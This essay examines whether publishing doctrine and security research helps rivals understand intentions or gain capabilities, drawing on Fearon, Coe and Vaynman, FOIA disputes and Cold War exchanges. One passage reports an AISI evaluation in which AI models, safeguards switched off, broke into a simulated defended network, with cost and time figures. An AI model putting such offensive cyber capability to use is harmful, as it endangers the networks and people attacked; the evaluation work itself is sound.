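# Publishing security research that adversaries can read: mutual understanding and capability transfer

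## What is published, who reads it, and the two effects in dispute

Armed forces, research institutes, security researchers and AI companies publish a great deal of work that rival governments can read. Some of it explains how a force intends to fight, or how a lock, a computer network or an AI model fails. Soldiers and security specialists have long argued over how much of this work should be public. AI researchers took up the argument in February 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020, *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*).

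The simplest case in this dispute is a single text that makes a rival both less afraid and more capable. Suppose an air force publishes its manual on choosing targets. Officers in a rival country may learn from it that the air force rules out the strikes they feared most. But the manual unavoidably gives them the procedure too, and they may copy it to choose their own targets better.

### Five kinds of publication

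Doctrine is a force's official written account of how it expects to fight. American joint doctrine, which covers all the services, is official advice. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*, the commander's judgement comes first in every situation. One example of such guidance is a 230-page American targeting manual from May 2016, which Popular Science covered in *The Pentagon won't say why its targeting manual was released online*. The manual sets out the rules for picking targets and checking that they are lawful, including the questions a commander must answer, such as how the adversary will probably react to losing the target.

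The same manual shows why the labels on government documents mislead newcomers. Classified documents hold official secrets and may be read only by people with a security clearance, but the owner of an unclassified document may still keep it from the public. The targeting manual was unclassified but labeled For Official Use Only, and it was kept on a website for military users until a copy appeared publicly. A document is cleared for public release when an official approves it for anybody to read.

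Strategic analysis is the study of what states want, what they have and how their choices affect one another. It often ends in advice to the author's own government. For example, *China's Military AI Wish List*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines what AI China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is seeking, and recommends American responses.

Technical security research finds a flaw in a system and explains how someone could exploit or repair it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of a 2003 paper on the master-key systems common in hotels and offices, where one key opens every door. The paper showed how to work out the master key from a single ordinary key, and stated that there was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up master keys.

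AI evaluations test what an AI model can do. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can give serious help with harmful tasks such as cyberattacks or weapons development. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to get the model's best performance. A system card is the developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two forms of one model that the company released with different safeguards.

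The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test on December 1, 2026 that illustrates most of these terms. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated, well-defended company network in every completed run, though the builders had planted no route in. An older OpenAI model failed every time. The faster of the two successful models needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders watched the network. AISI also noted that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could all improve the result. Such a score therefore depends on both the model and the amount of elicitation, and doesn't by itself show how much more the model could do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests,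 warns that testing only with safeguards in place makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

A threat assessment is a published judgement of what an adversary, or a technology in an adversary's hands, can do and is likely to do. This focus distinguishes it from strategic analysis, although the two overlap. *China Accelerates Modernization by Applying Lessons From Russia-Ukraine War* (2025), a US Army assessment of the PLA, is marked on its first page as approved for public release and unlimited distribution.

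### Rivals as addressees and rivals as onlookers

An adversary audience consists of readers who serve or advise a rival state, and publishers sometimes want to reach them. China's defence ministry runs an English-language news site, China Military Online. *What the PLA Air Force Says About Itself* (Allen and Lafferty, 2023) treats the site as one of the main channels through which the Chinese air force presents itself to foreigners. The US Air Force has published a professional journal in Chinese.

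More often, a rival reads material written for someone else. The Federation of American Scientists' *How would China fight a war against the US?* introduces *Chinese Tactics*, a 250-page US Army manual from 2021 intended mainly to make American troops' training realistic. Any Chinese officer can also read it and learn how the Americans see China's forces. Chinese material reaches foreign readers too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Eavesdropping on the Chinese Military* (1994) opens with a foreign diplomat finding a book in a Beijing bookshop about whether China's forces could win the next war. The book was meant for restricted circulation inside China, but a shop assistant had apparently put it on the open shelves by mistake.

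Many publications fall in between. When the targeting manual appeared online, a spokesman said the Joint Staff had not released it to the public, though officials had prepared it for four close allies. In December 2025, the British government offered AISI's first trends report to decision makers "in the UK and across the world", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. That description includes rivals without singling them out.

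Adversaries read published material in an organised way. *Private Eyes* (Haver, 2023), a study for the security company Recorded Future, collected records of 50 projects in which the PLA and Chinese defence firms sought to buy open-source intelligence, meaning intelligence drawn from public material. The subjects they wanted included foreign doctrine and the operational concepts of the US Marine Corps. In a tender of September 2020, a body linked to the PLA's Academy of Military Science asked for software to collect, translate and analyse foreign scientific material automatically, in place of staff who browsed websites and pasted text by hand. The adversary audience therefore extends beyond a few specialists, and even an obscure publication is likely to reach it.

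The intended audience also affects what a rival can learn from a document. A government addressing a rival chooses its words for effect, so the rival will discount them. A training manual is harder to dismiss because the force's own soldiers have to use it. But the detail, candour and practical use that make a manual good evidence of intentions also make it good instruction.

### Understanding, capability transfer and exposure

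Mutual understanding here means that each side holds more accurate beliefs about the other's intentions, fears and limits. It doesn't imply agreement or trust, since two governments may understand each other perfectly and conclude that they are enemies. Publication doesn't guarantee mutual understanding either. *Lost in Translation* (Kulacki, 2006) describes an American commission that mistook a Chinese magazine essay for evidence of strategies to defeat the United States in a future space war. The essay was written by a junior officer, was not a statement of policy, and mostly dealt with matters such as American recruiting problems.

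Capability transfer is a gain in what a rival can do that it would not have made, or not as soon, without the publication. A rival that was about to discover a technique, or had already stolen it, therefore gains little from its publication. Shevlane and Dafoe call the chance that the rival would have the knowledge anyway "counterfactual possession". The rival must also be able to understand the text and use it, an ability known as absorptive capacity. Part of what it needs may be tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice or from experienced colleagues and which no document contains. This barrier can fall, however. AISI's trends report found that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work they previously could not do.

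Besides the two effects in dispute, publication can have a third, exposure, when it reveals the publisher's own weak points. For 25 years the Pentagon's weapons-testing office issued unclassified annual reports that often described where American systems performed poorly or were hard to maintain. On July 30, 2026, its director withdrew them from public view. The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026) gives the department's reason, which was that adversaries could use AI to assemble scattered facts into "highly detailed vulnerability profiles". A rival who learns from such a report that a certain radar often breaks down knows where to attack but has gained no new skill. That advantage lasts until the owner repairs the radar, whereas a rival who learns a technique keeps it and can use it against third parties too. The master-key paper both taught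 a method and revealed that a very large number of existing doors were vulnerable to it.

### Who publishes more, and who can read it

American forces publish far more about how they fight than Chinese or Russian forces do. Micah Zenko, then a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, told Popular Science after the manual appeared that no other great power made its doctrine so widely available. Foreign scholars of the PLA have few sources, and those are ageing. The most authoritative edition of its main text on strategy dates from 2013, and the one authoritative textbook on campaigns dates from 2006, according to War on the Rocks' *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*. China's Central Military Commission issued new guidelines on joint operations in November 2020 but has not published the full text. Chinese rules of February 2025 also restricted what anyone may post online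 about weapons tests, drills and the structure of units.

The gap is a matter of degree, and the United States has become less open. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Joint Chiefs had issued their new foundational doctrine on joint warfighting without making it public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart from March 2025, has links to current joint publications that work only for holders of a Common Access Card, an identity card that requires an FBI background check. On the Chinese side, secrecy has a drawback that limits it. Erickson's *Observations on PLA Studies* reproduces an argument by the analyst Peter Mattis that officers in any force hoping to run fast, closely coordinated operations need to discuss equipment and tactics as professionals, and can do so only in the open. Mattis was writing about a boom in Chinese military publications, while a more recent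 complaint is that sources are drying up, but the two accounts may both be true of different years.

Language adds to the imbalance. *A War by Words* (2020) cites an estimate that in 2015 about 200,000 Americans were studying Chinese, while 300 to 400 million Chinese were studying English. These figures cover whole populations, but it is fairly safe to infer from them that more Chinese officers read English than American officers read Chinese. Three lecturers at a Chinese air force academy indirectly supported this in February 2026, when they complained in print that military English courses taught reading at the expense of speech. The Star's *Chinese military urged to overhaul English teaching to improve language skills* (2026) reports that reading documents took up 60 per cent of one academy's programme. In a survey, 70 per cent of students could master the military terms in their textbooks,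 but only 30 per cent could explain their technical requirements in a simulated arms purchase. Poor spoken English is a real handicap in peacekeeping or selling drones, but it hardly matters for reading American manuals.

The United States has meanwhile made Chinese texts harder for its own public to read. In 2013, a government service that had supplied universities and libraries with translations of foreign media for decades stopped doing so. Machine translation now makes up for part of the loss, and it helps Chinese readers just as much.

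### Three positions

Some analysts think open publication promotes stability. A former RAND and Pentagon analyst argues in War on the Rocks that planners who lack a rival's texts rely on worst-case guesses or assume the rival thinks as they do. In wargames, he has watched American colleagues playing China propose attacks on civilians or nuclear first strikes early in a conflict. He thinks Chinese doctrine and past conduct point to a much more calculated approach. He calls the texts guideposts to behaviour, but he acknowledges that newer ones might not ease the rivalry at all.

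Others think publication helps rivals, which was the Pentagon's reason for withdrawing the test reports. Haver's study supports this view. She judges it very likely that the West's openness gives the PLA an intelligence advantage, because the Chinese system is closed to Western forces. This argument gets stronger as software gets better at combining facts that are harmless on their own. Critics of the withdrawal answer that secrecy also hides faults. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that hiding reports of malfunctions could get service members killed.

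The remaining view is that the effect depends on what the publication contains and who can use it. Shevlane and Dafoe note that software flaws are often easy to patch and the patches spread quickly, so disclosure tends to favour defenders. But a flaw in millions of physical locks is expensive to fix, and some viruses have no vaccine. The attackers who gain most are those skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it themselves. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar distinction in AI testing. A country may find it in its own interest to warn others that a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse, but methods for drawing out more of the system's dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that a full test transcript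 helps outsiders check a company's results but may also contain hazardous information, and suggests redaction as one remedy.

The first two camps often have different material in mind. Those who value openness for the sake of stability mostly want to read about aims, limits and the conditions under which a state would fight, while those who fear openness worry about methods and defects. If an author can separate the two kinds of material, much of the disagreement disappears. It remains when the same paragraph contains both, as in a targeting manual, and when a rival can work out the sensitive material from what is still published.

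## What published doctrine tells a rival about intentions and weak points

A government that wants to calm a rival can announce that it has no plan to attack, but a government preparing an attack would announce the same thing. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used this problem to help explain why wars happen. War is costly, so under most conditions there is some settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. They may fail to find it because each has private information about its own strength, plans or willingness to fight, and reasons to misrepresent it.

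Fearon uses a simple model to show why talk alone doesn't reveal a state's intentions. One state can seize part of a disputed territory, and its neighbour must then accept the loss or go to war. Before the seizure, the neighbour may announce what it would fight for. If the first state believed these announcements and took less after a fierce one, the neighbour would always make a fierce one, whether or not it meant to fight, and the first state would learn nothing. Peaceful statements are also uninformative, because an aggressor gains a great deal when its rival lowers its guard.

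In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier, and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Meanwhile, the German chancellor hid how strongly he supported Austria, because admitting it would have made Germany look like the aggressor.

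Fearon concludes that a signal is informative only if it carries a burden or risk that would deter a weaker or less determined state from sending it. His examples include mobilising troops, signing alliances and making public commitments that would hurt leaders at home if they broke them. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, found that when two states bargain over two issues at once, even statements without such burdens or risks can change beliefs dramatically. A published strategy that ranks its author's concerns may therefore be somewhat informative, though Trager modelled threats in a crisis and not documents.

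### Why a rival may believe a manual

Manuals meet the condition quite well, although Fearon's examples don't include them. An army's officers train by its manuals, so a false one would teach them to fight in a way that their commanders don't intend. To avoid this, the army would have to issue a true manual as well and keep thousands of readers quiet about it, while an honest army has neither problem.

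*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) describes a rough parallel. During difficult negotiations in 1887, Bismarck showed the Russian ambassador Germany's secret treaty with Austria, and Russia accepted his terms. The treaty was harder to dismiss than a speech about Germany's commitments because Bismarck had signed it for another purpose and with another government.

A force might publish a manual for show and train by a different doctrine. Its rival can check for this by comparing the manual with the force's exercises and the equipment it buys. If the manual tells pilots to scatter their aircraft in a crisis but they never practise it, the rival should discount the manual.

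Technical details are easier to fake than procedures. In the 1980s, the United States apparently fed Soviet collectors misleading information about stealth aircraft, according to Green and Long's *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017). The deception did little harm to American forces because no American pilot had to fly by the false details. The argument from training therefore applies only to texts that a force's own people use. The Pentagon forbids its press officers to take part in deception, on the ground that this would destroy future trust in what they say, according to a November 2015 public affairs manual cited in the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Seeks FOIA Exemption for Military Doctrine*. But a rival cannot check whether the Pentagon follows this rule.

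Secret annexes are a more serious objection than fake manuals. An army can publish an accurate but incomplete text and put the rest in a classified supplement. Its own officers can read both, so it can mislead foreigners without misleading them. American doctrine is divided in roughly this way, with most manuals public and a few classified. The Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Again Seeks FOIA Exemption for Military Doctrine* (2016) describes a group in between that is unclassified but restricted, including manuals on special forces' air operations and on countering explosives.

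Secrecy also harms training, however. Green and Long describe classified wargames in which many players lacked clearance for the most secret weapons and had to trust that the weapons would work. One wargamer called such weapons "magic pixie dust". Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, adds that a weapon kept wholly secret tends to perform poorly because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions.

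An army can't hide how its brigades move and supply themselves in a secret annex, because tens of thousands of people have to know it. But it can hide a plan for a cyberattack or a surprise missile strike that a few dozen people would carry out. Published doctrine should therefore be most reliable on large operations that need a lot of practice, and least reliable on sudden attacks, which are often what a rival fears most.

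Even a complete and honest manual describes only how a force expects to fight if its government orders it to, and the government may give that order for reasons no manual covers. A rival can learn a good deal from it about the force's habits and restraints, but much less about whether war is coming.

### How openness can shift the military balance

Fearon also saw why a government might keep quiet. A state that knows its enemy's plans does better in war, and therefore in the bargaining before it, so governments rarely publish war plans. Fearon left the theory to others, and Lindsey worked it out 20 years later. In Lindsey's model, one side chooses between two ways of fighting and the other tries to prepare for the one it chooses. If the first side proves its strength to get a better settlement, it may also show its opponent what to prepare for. Under some conditions, both strong and weak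 states prefer to say nothing and fight, even when they could prove their strength without effort or expense.

In 1943, Sicily was the Allies' only reasonable target in the Mediterranean. They worked hard to persuade the Germans that they had an army ready to invade Greece, and some German forces moved away from Sicily as a result. Being open about Allied strength in the region would have ruined the deception.

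Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, set out the same difficulty for states that are trying to avoid an arms race. One state could build weapons in secret. Another will arm in response, or attack, unless it can be confident that this isn't happening. Both would be better off with an agreement, and the agreement has to meet two conditions:

- **Transparency:** the first state must be open enough that the second would probably catch it cheating. This sets a minimum level of openness.
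- **Security:** inspectors who look for forbidden weapons also see other things, such as how well a base is defended. If they learn too much, the second state will do better by attacking or arming than by keeping the agreement. This sets a maximum.

An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. Coe and Vaynman also prove that if openness had no military side effects, the two states could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat.

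The room between the two limits depends largely on which other secrets a country would reveal by showing the thing in question. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, since spies and reporters could see a battleship under construction. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain refused. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that some stocks of war material had become dangerously low, which was tolerable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers also worried that if France, a friendly country, saw how little Britain had, it would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

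Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, and full inspections could have proved it. But the office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed visits to his palaces and to that office. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

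Coe and Vaynman wrote about monitoring weapons, but their argument also applies to published doctrine. They treat voluntary reports as one form of openness and warn that readers may infer things from a report that its author never meant to disclose. A published manual carries the same risk, and publication is harder to reverse than inspection, because a state can expel inspectors but a rival keeps its copy of the manual.

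Careful design of inspections can make agreement easier. In the early 1980s, American negotiators proposed inspections of Soviet missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised that they could not accept such inspections at home. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was narrower. At one factory, a sensor showed whether each missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the others. Vaynman has since argued in a book that domestic political upheaval can also lead rivals to agree.

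### A worked example

Suppose an air force expects to lose its main airfields in the first hours of a war. Under its published manual, pilots would therefore scatter to a dozen named stretches of motorway and fire only after an attack. Aircraft spread out this way are badly placed to launch a surprise attack, so a nervous rival would find the manual reassuring, but would also learn from it which roads to bomb.

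The table gives invented figures for three choices. The expected loss is the chance of war multiplied by the air force's loss if war comes.

| What the air force publishes | Chance of war | Loss if war comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| The whole manual | 6% | 150 | 9 |
| The manual without the list of roads | 7% | 100 | 7 |

Publishing the whole manual is slightly better than silence here, because it cuts the chance of war by a factor of about 1.7 (from 10 to 6 per cent) and raises the loss in a war by a factor of only 1.5. In general, publishing lowers the expected loss when the chance of war falls by a larger factor than the loss rises. If knowing the roads let the rival do damage of 180 instead of 150, the expected loss would be 10.8, and silence would be better, with an expected loss of 10.

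The 6 per cent also assumes that publishing the list of roads doesn't make the rival more likely to attack. With a loss of 150, publication does harm once the chance of war exceeds about 6.7 per cent, so even a slight increase would cancel the gain. This is a small example of Coe and Vaynman's security condition.

The result depends heavily on why the rival might attack. Reading the manual reassures a rival that would attack out of fear. An ambitious rival was never afraid, so the chance of war stays at 10 per cent or rises, and the expected loss is at least 15. A government deciding whether to publish often doesn't know which kind of rival it has.

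Leaving out the list is the best choice in the table. The shorter text is a little less convincing, so the chance of war falls only to 7 per cent, but it gives the rival no targets. This solution fails if the rival can compile the list itself, perhaps by looking for long, straight stretches of motorway without bridges. Publishing the whole manual would then do the air force little extra harm.

### Showing a capability or hiding it

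The air force in the example wants to look harmless, but states also publish to look dangerous, because a weapon that nobody knows about can't deter anyone. Most weapons still work after the enemy learns of them. Green and Long are interested in weapons that may not, such as a method of disabling missiles through a software flaw that the enemy could repair.

Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal*, argue that states in a long peacetime rivalry are more likely to reveal such a capability under two conditions. One is that the capability could be duplicated, so that losing it would not be a disaster. The other is that the rival may be unable to counter it. Their 2017 article gives cases on both sides:

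- In the 1960s, the United States could track Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. A spy ring told the Soviets, and it took the Americans years to recover some of the ability.
- East German intelligence sources described an American programme of the early 1980s for disrupting Soviet command systems. The Americans gave no hint of it, apparently because the Soviets could have closed the gaps fairly easily.
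- In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying. The interception method was useful but not unique. New procedures and encryption would have been expensive, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist the change.

A government can also show what a capability does while hiding how it works. Holmes suggests letting others know that a force can hit ships accurately at a certain distance while withholding the data on the missile and its sensors. The United States handled stealth similarly. By 1988 the CIA believed that Soviet knowledge of stealth had helped Moscow anticipate the threat, but had no evidence of a working countermeasure. Revealing a weapon may also lead a rival to waste money. An essay in War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft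 among the successes of this approach.

Green and Long's conditions suggest which manuals are safe to publish. A rival that reads how American air and ground forces work together would have to retrain its own forces for years to respond effectively, but a bomb-maker who reads how American soldiers find and disarm explosives might only have to change the trigger to defeat their methods. The Army's restriction on its explosives manual is therefore easy to defend, while a similar restriction on general doctrine would need a better reason.

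### American disputes over releasing doctrine

The United States has not followed any such rule consistently. The National Military Strategy, in which the country's most senior officers set out their approach, had been public since the late 1990s, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff classified it again in 2016. A spokesman said this would make it harder for adversaries to develop counter-strategies and would help the chairman give the president his best military advice. Sebastian Sprenger, an editor at Defense News, objected that the detailed plans were in other documents. He argued that an open statement of the country's main interests reassures allies and deters enemies.

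A few weeks later, the targeting manual appeared online. Micah Zenko, a scholar who discussed it with Popular Science, had obtained an earlier targeting publication in 2013 through a public records request under the Freedom of Information Act. The magazine's reporter suggested that officials might have wanted the new manual to influence how other armed forces choose targets. Zenko said that civilian officials at the Pentagon were trying to reinforce norms of precise and lawful force, which would make it more jarring if the next administration broke with them.

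The Pentagon has tried repeatedly to change that law. In 2011 the Supreme Court narrowed an exemption that the department had used to withhold tactics and procedures, and in 2015 the department asked Congress for a new one. The Federation of American Scientists reported in June 2021 that the Pentagon had made a similar request every year since then and that Congress had always refused. An internal Pentagon document attributed the first refusal to jurisdiction and process, so the refusals weren't necessarily a judgement on the Pentagon's argument.

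Another Department of Defense proposal, *Treatment Under Freedom of Information Act*, followed in 2026. It would let the secretary exempt from disclosure "controlled unclassified information", which isn't secret but has restrictions on its handling. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the material would also have to concern national security, and the secretary would have to determine in writing that the harm of disclosure outweighed the public interest. Common Dreams reported that the change could affect internal records on rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force.

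The Pentagon argues that its operations, and people's lives, depend on adversaries not knowing its methods in advance. In 2017 it warned that an adversary would learn "how our forces operate in given situations", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DoD Again Seeks FOIA Exemption for Military Tactics*. Advocates of openness want a rival to learn almost exactly that. The two sides disagree about whether this knowledge would make the rival calmer or more dangerous.

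Critics reply that the exemption would protect very little. The Federation argued in its post on the first request that any prudent commander must assume adversaries already have the unclassified manuals, since the government has failed to protect far more sensitive material. The exemption would instead deny access to citizens, who have good reason to ask about matters such as interrogation and offensive cyber operations, and to allies outside the small group with whom Washington shares such documents. The Freedom of the Press Foundation adds that existing exemptions already protect properly classified material.

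The reply that rivals will obtain the manuals anyway is strong when the rival is China or Russia, which have large intelligence services. It is weaker for an insurgent group that can download a manual but not steal one, and theft may take time even for a major power. The reply also weakens the case for publishing manuals to reassure rivals, because rivals who obtain them anyway can be reassured without publication and may trust a stolen copy more than a published one.

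There is little evidence of harm from past releases. The National Security Archive's *DOD Trying to Expand FOIA Exemptions for Third Year in a Row* (2017) quotes Liz Hempowicz of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. She said congressional staff had asked the Pentagon whether it had ever had to release something the exemption would have covered, and it had not. This counts against the claim of an urgent gap. But the Federation's 2016 post says the Pentagon was already withholding restricted manuals through delay and doubtful legal arguments. The lack of harmful releases may only show that those methods worked.

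Citizens' access to doctrine also affects whether a rival can believe it. Fearon's costly signals include commitments that leaders would be punished for breaking at home, and voters can't punish a breach of rules they have never seen. A rival therefore has more reason to trust limits on targeting that the American public can read than limits it knows only from a stolen copy. This effect is much weaker where leaders don't answer to voters, so China would gain less credibility than the United States by publishing its doctrine in full.

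## Whether rivals who read each other understand each other better

A rival can trust a text and still misunderstand it. The rival's analysts have to find the text, work out who wrote it and for whom, and follow ideas that may have no close equivalent in their own language. Almost all the evidence on how often they succeed comes from single cases, and hardly anyone has recorded what readers believed before and after reading a text.

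### An American journal for Chinese officers

The US Air Force translated its main professional journal, *Air & Space Power Journal*, for China's officers, although most publishers leave a rival to do its own translating. *Kong tian li liang za zhi* (Air University Press, 2007) was the Chinese edition, and a library catalogue records twelve volumes of it, published quarterly from 2007 to 2018. The Air Force had produced a Spanish edition since 1949 and also had French, Portuguese and Arabic ones. The Chinese edition was unusual because its readers belonged to a likely opponent.

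Each edition had its own content, so the editors could choose articles with Chinese readers in mind. A Chinese officer therefore had good reason to be suspicious. A foreign air force that pays for a journal in his language presumably wants something from him, and American pilots did not train from what it printed. But he could check the Chinese edition against the English one, where American officers argued with one another.

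The journal also published Chinese authors. In *China's Perspective on Nuclear Deterrence* (2009), Yao Yunzhu explained her country's nuclear policy in American terms. Yao, then a senior colonel at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had long studied American strategy. She first gave the text as a talk in July 2009 in Omaha, Nebraska, at a symposium of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces. The Chinese edition printed it that December, and the English edition followed in March 2010.

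According to Yao, China rejected the concept of deterrence for much of the Cold War because American usage had associated the term with blackmail and coercion. Chinese strategists accepted it only after a debate in the late 1980s and early 1990s, although she says their policy had followed its logic all along.

She then used American categories to show where the two countries differed. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it can deter an attack only by threatening to retaliate. It needs weapons that would survive a first strike, and has no use for battlefield ones. It uses its nuclear weapons to protect only its own territory, while the United States also protects its allies. China would treat any nuclear attack, however small the warhead, as grounds for a nuclear reply.

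Yao also answered a common American complaint, that China says too little about the size and make-up of its arsenal. A state can deter an opponent by convincing it that it would lose more than it gained by attacking, or by leaving it too unsure to decide. Yao thought the second method made sense for a country that has renounced first use and doesn't want to spend much on weapons it can't use. This gave Americans who had taken Chinese secrecy as a sign of aggressive plans another explanation to consider.

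Hearing why China kept its arsenal secret didn't end American concern about it. In May 2010, *A Chinese Perspective on the Nuclear Posture Review* (Yao 2010), written for an American research institute, discussed the Obama administration's new statement of nuclear policy. In that statement, the administration described China as a partner but still expressed concern about its nuclear modernisation, lack of transparency and future intentions. Strategic Command had heard Yao's reasons for the secrecy nine months earlier, but knowing why a rival hides its arsenal doesn't reveal how large the arsenal is or will become.

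Her article has also held up only in part. Yao expected China's policy to stay the same but allowed that American missile defences might make it reconsider the size of its forces. China has since expanded them so fast that analysts now debate whether it might use nuclear weapons pre-emptively or to coerce others, according to War on the Rocks. Readers who had noticed her caveat about missile defences would have been less surprised than those who remembered only her promise of a lean force.

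Some readers misread the article. On an English-language forum about Chinese defence, one member summarised it for others who couldn't read Chinese. He said that China would continue to pursue "limited" deterrence, a posture that allows a state to use nuclear weapons to control a conventional war. Yao had attributed this view to some American experts and argued against it.

Xu (2012), a second Chinese author, wrote about deterrence in the English edition, and Jiang Guocheng, the editor of the Chinese edition, drafted the translation. The article began as lectures to Tanzanian officers, and a slightly different version had already appeared in a Chinese journal, so American readers had some assurance that Xu hadn't written the argument for them.

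No PLA journal appears to have given an American officer the kind of space that the US Air Force gave Yao, although Allen and Lafferty note that China Military Online describes itself as a platform for building up "international communication capacity".

In 2018 the Air Force replaced the Chinese edition with the *Journal of Indo-Pacific Affairs*, published in English. Air University Press wrote in its launch notice that the new journal was for the US Air Force and "the world's other English-speaking militaries". The Air Force doesn't appear to have publicly explained why it stopped addressing Chinese readers. Money is a possible reason, since defence cuts had ended the Arabic and Portuguese editions in 2013. Air University Press's *AU Press Journal Archives* now describes the successor in the past tense and doesn't list the Chinese edition.

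Nobody appears to have measured the edition's effect either. Some Chinese officers do read American air force writing. RAND (2018) found PLA authors whose slogan about bright eyes, strong fists and long arms seemed to imitate the US Air Force's "global vigilance, global reach, and global power". But they could have found the American slogan elsewhere, and borrowing it doesn't show that they understood American aims any better.

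### Two Cold War exchanges

Soviet and American scientists had a longer conversation about missile defence. In the 1960s both governments were developing interceptors to shoot down nuclear missiles. Many American scientists had come to think such defences dangerous, because each side would respond to the other's interceptors by building more missiles. In a crisis, a state might also strike first, hoping its interceptors could stop the enemy's remaining missiles.

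Soviet leaders found this perverse. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin angrily rejected the idea that defending one's own people could be wrong. Scientists had been making the same case in private since at least 1964, when Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann presented it in India at one of the Pugwash Conferences. These conferences had brought together scientists from both blocs since 1957. A smaller Soviet-American group under Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, kept the discussion going.

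Part of the case was also public. In March 1968 the physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe explained in *Scientific American* how an attacker could defeat the planned American system with decoys and other fairly cheap devices. The article helped Soviet readers understand why many Americans distrusted missile defence, but it also taught them how to get past an American system. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty that limited each of them to two missile-defence sites.

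Emanuel Adler, in *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), credits a community of American arms-control specialists with developing these ideas and spreading them to their Soviet counterparts. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) gives more weight to the Soviet side. In a highly centralised state, outsiders had little access to policymaking, but a few well-placed scientists could take an argument directly to the leadership, which could then act on it.

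Critics argue more simply that a treaty suited Soviet leaders whether or not they accepted the theory, because the Soviet missile defence system around Moscow was limited and the United States was about to build a more advanced one. The timing fits both accounts. The best evidence for persuasion comes from the 1980s, when Soviet scientists used much the same reasoning against President Reagan's plan for missile defence in space. They had clearly absorbed the argument by then, but that doesn't prove it decided Soviet policy in 1972.

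The second exchange was official and much shorter. In January 1990, 35 states from both blocs and neutral Europe began a three-week seminar in Vienna on military doctrine. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer, and Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the Soviet general staff, took part. Delegations explained their doctrine, forces, training and budgets, and answered questions from the other side.

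The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, declared in 1987 that its doctrine was purely defensive. Western officers doubted this, since Soviet forces in central Europe had the tanks for a rapid advance west. But in December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev promised to withdraw six tank divisions from the region, so by the time of the seminar Western officers could compare Soviet statements with troop movements. The seminar's own effect is hard to isolate because the Berlin Wall had opened two months earlier and the Warsaw Pact was falling apart. Those events probably did more than any briefing to change Western minds.

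In both exchanges, a listener who thought a claim absurd could say so and hear the reply, which a published article doesn't allow. Kosygin's outburst at least showed the Americans which part of their argument had failed. The Chinese edition of the Air Force journal offered a much weaker version of this by giving an email address for readers' comments.

### The "Gerasimov doctrine"

The best-known recent misreading began in February 2013, when the Russian newspaper *Military-Industrial Courier*, which anybody could buy, published a speech by General Valery Gerasimov, the new chief of Russia's general staff. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *The story of General Gerasimov* (2023) quotes its main claims. Gerasimov said that the line between war and peace was fading and that states no longer declared their wars. He said the popular uprisings in North Africa and the Middle East showed that a prosperous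 country could collapse into fighting and foreign intervention within months or even days. He argued that Russia's opponents were using such methods against it and that it had to develop a response.

A year later Russia annexed Crimea, and analysts "seized on" the article as the theory behind the operation (Jamestown Foundation, 2014). In July 2014 Mark Galeotti, a British specialist on Russian security, published a partial translation on his blog with his comments. Automatic Ballpoint's *There is no ‘new way of war’. It is not Gerasimov’s* (2018) quotes him explaining that he called it "The 'Gerasimov Doctrine'" because he wanted a snappy title. The name spread much further than the comments. An article in Small Wars Journal treated the doctrine as part of an official Russian code for a new kind of war. In March 2018 Galeotti (2018) withdrew the phrase in *Foreign Policy*, writing that the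 doctrine didn't exist and that believing in it hid the real challenge from Russia.

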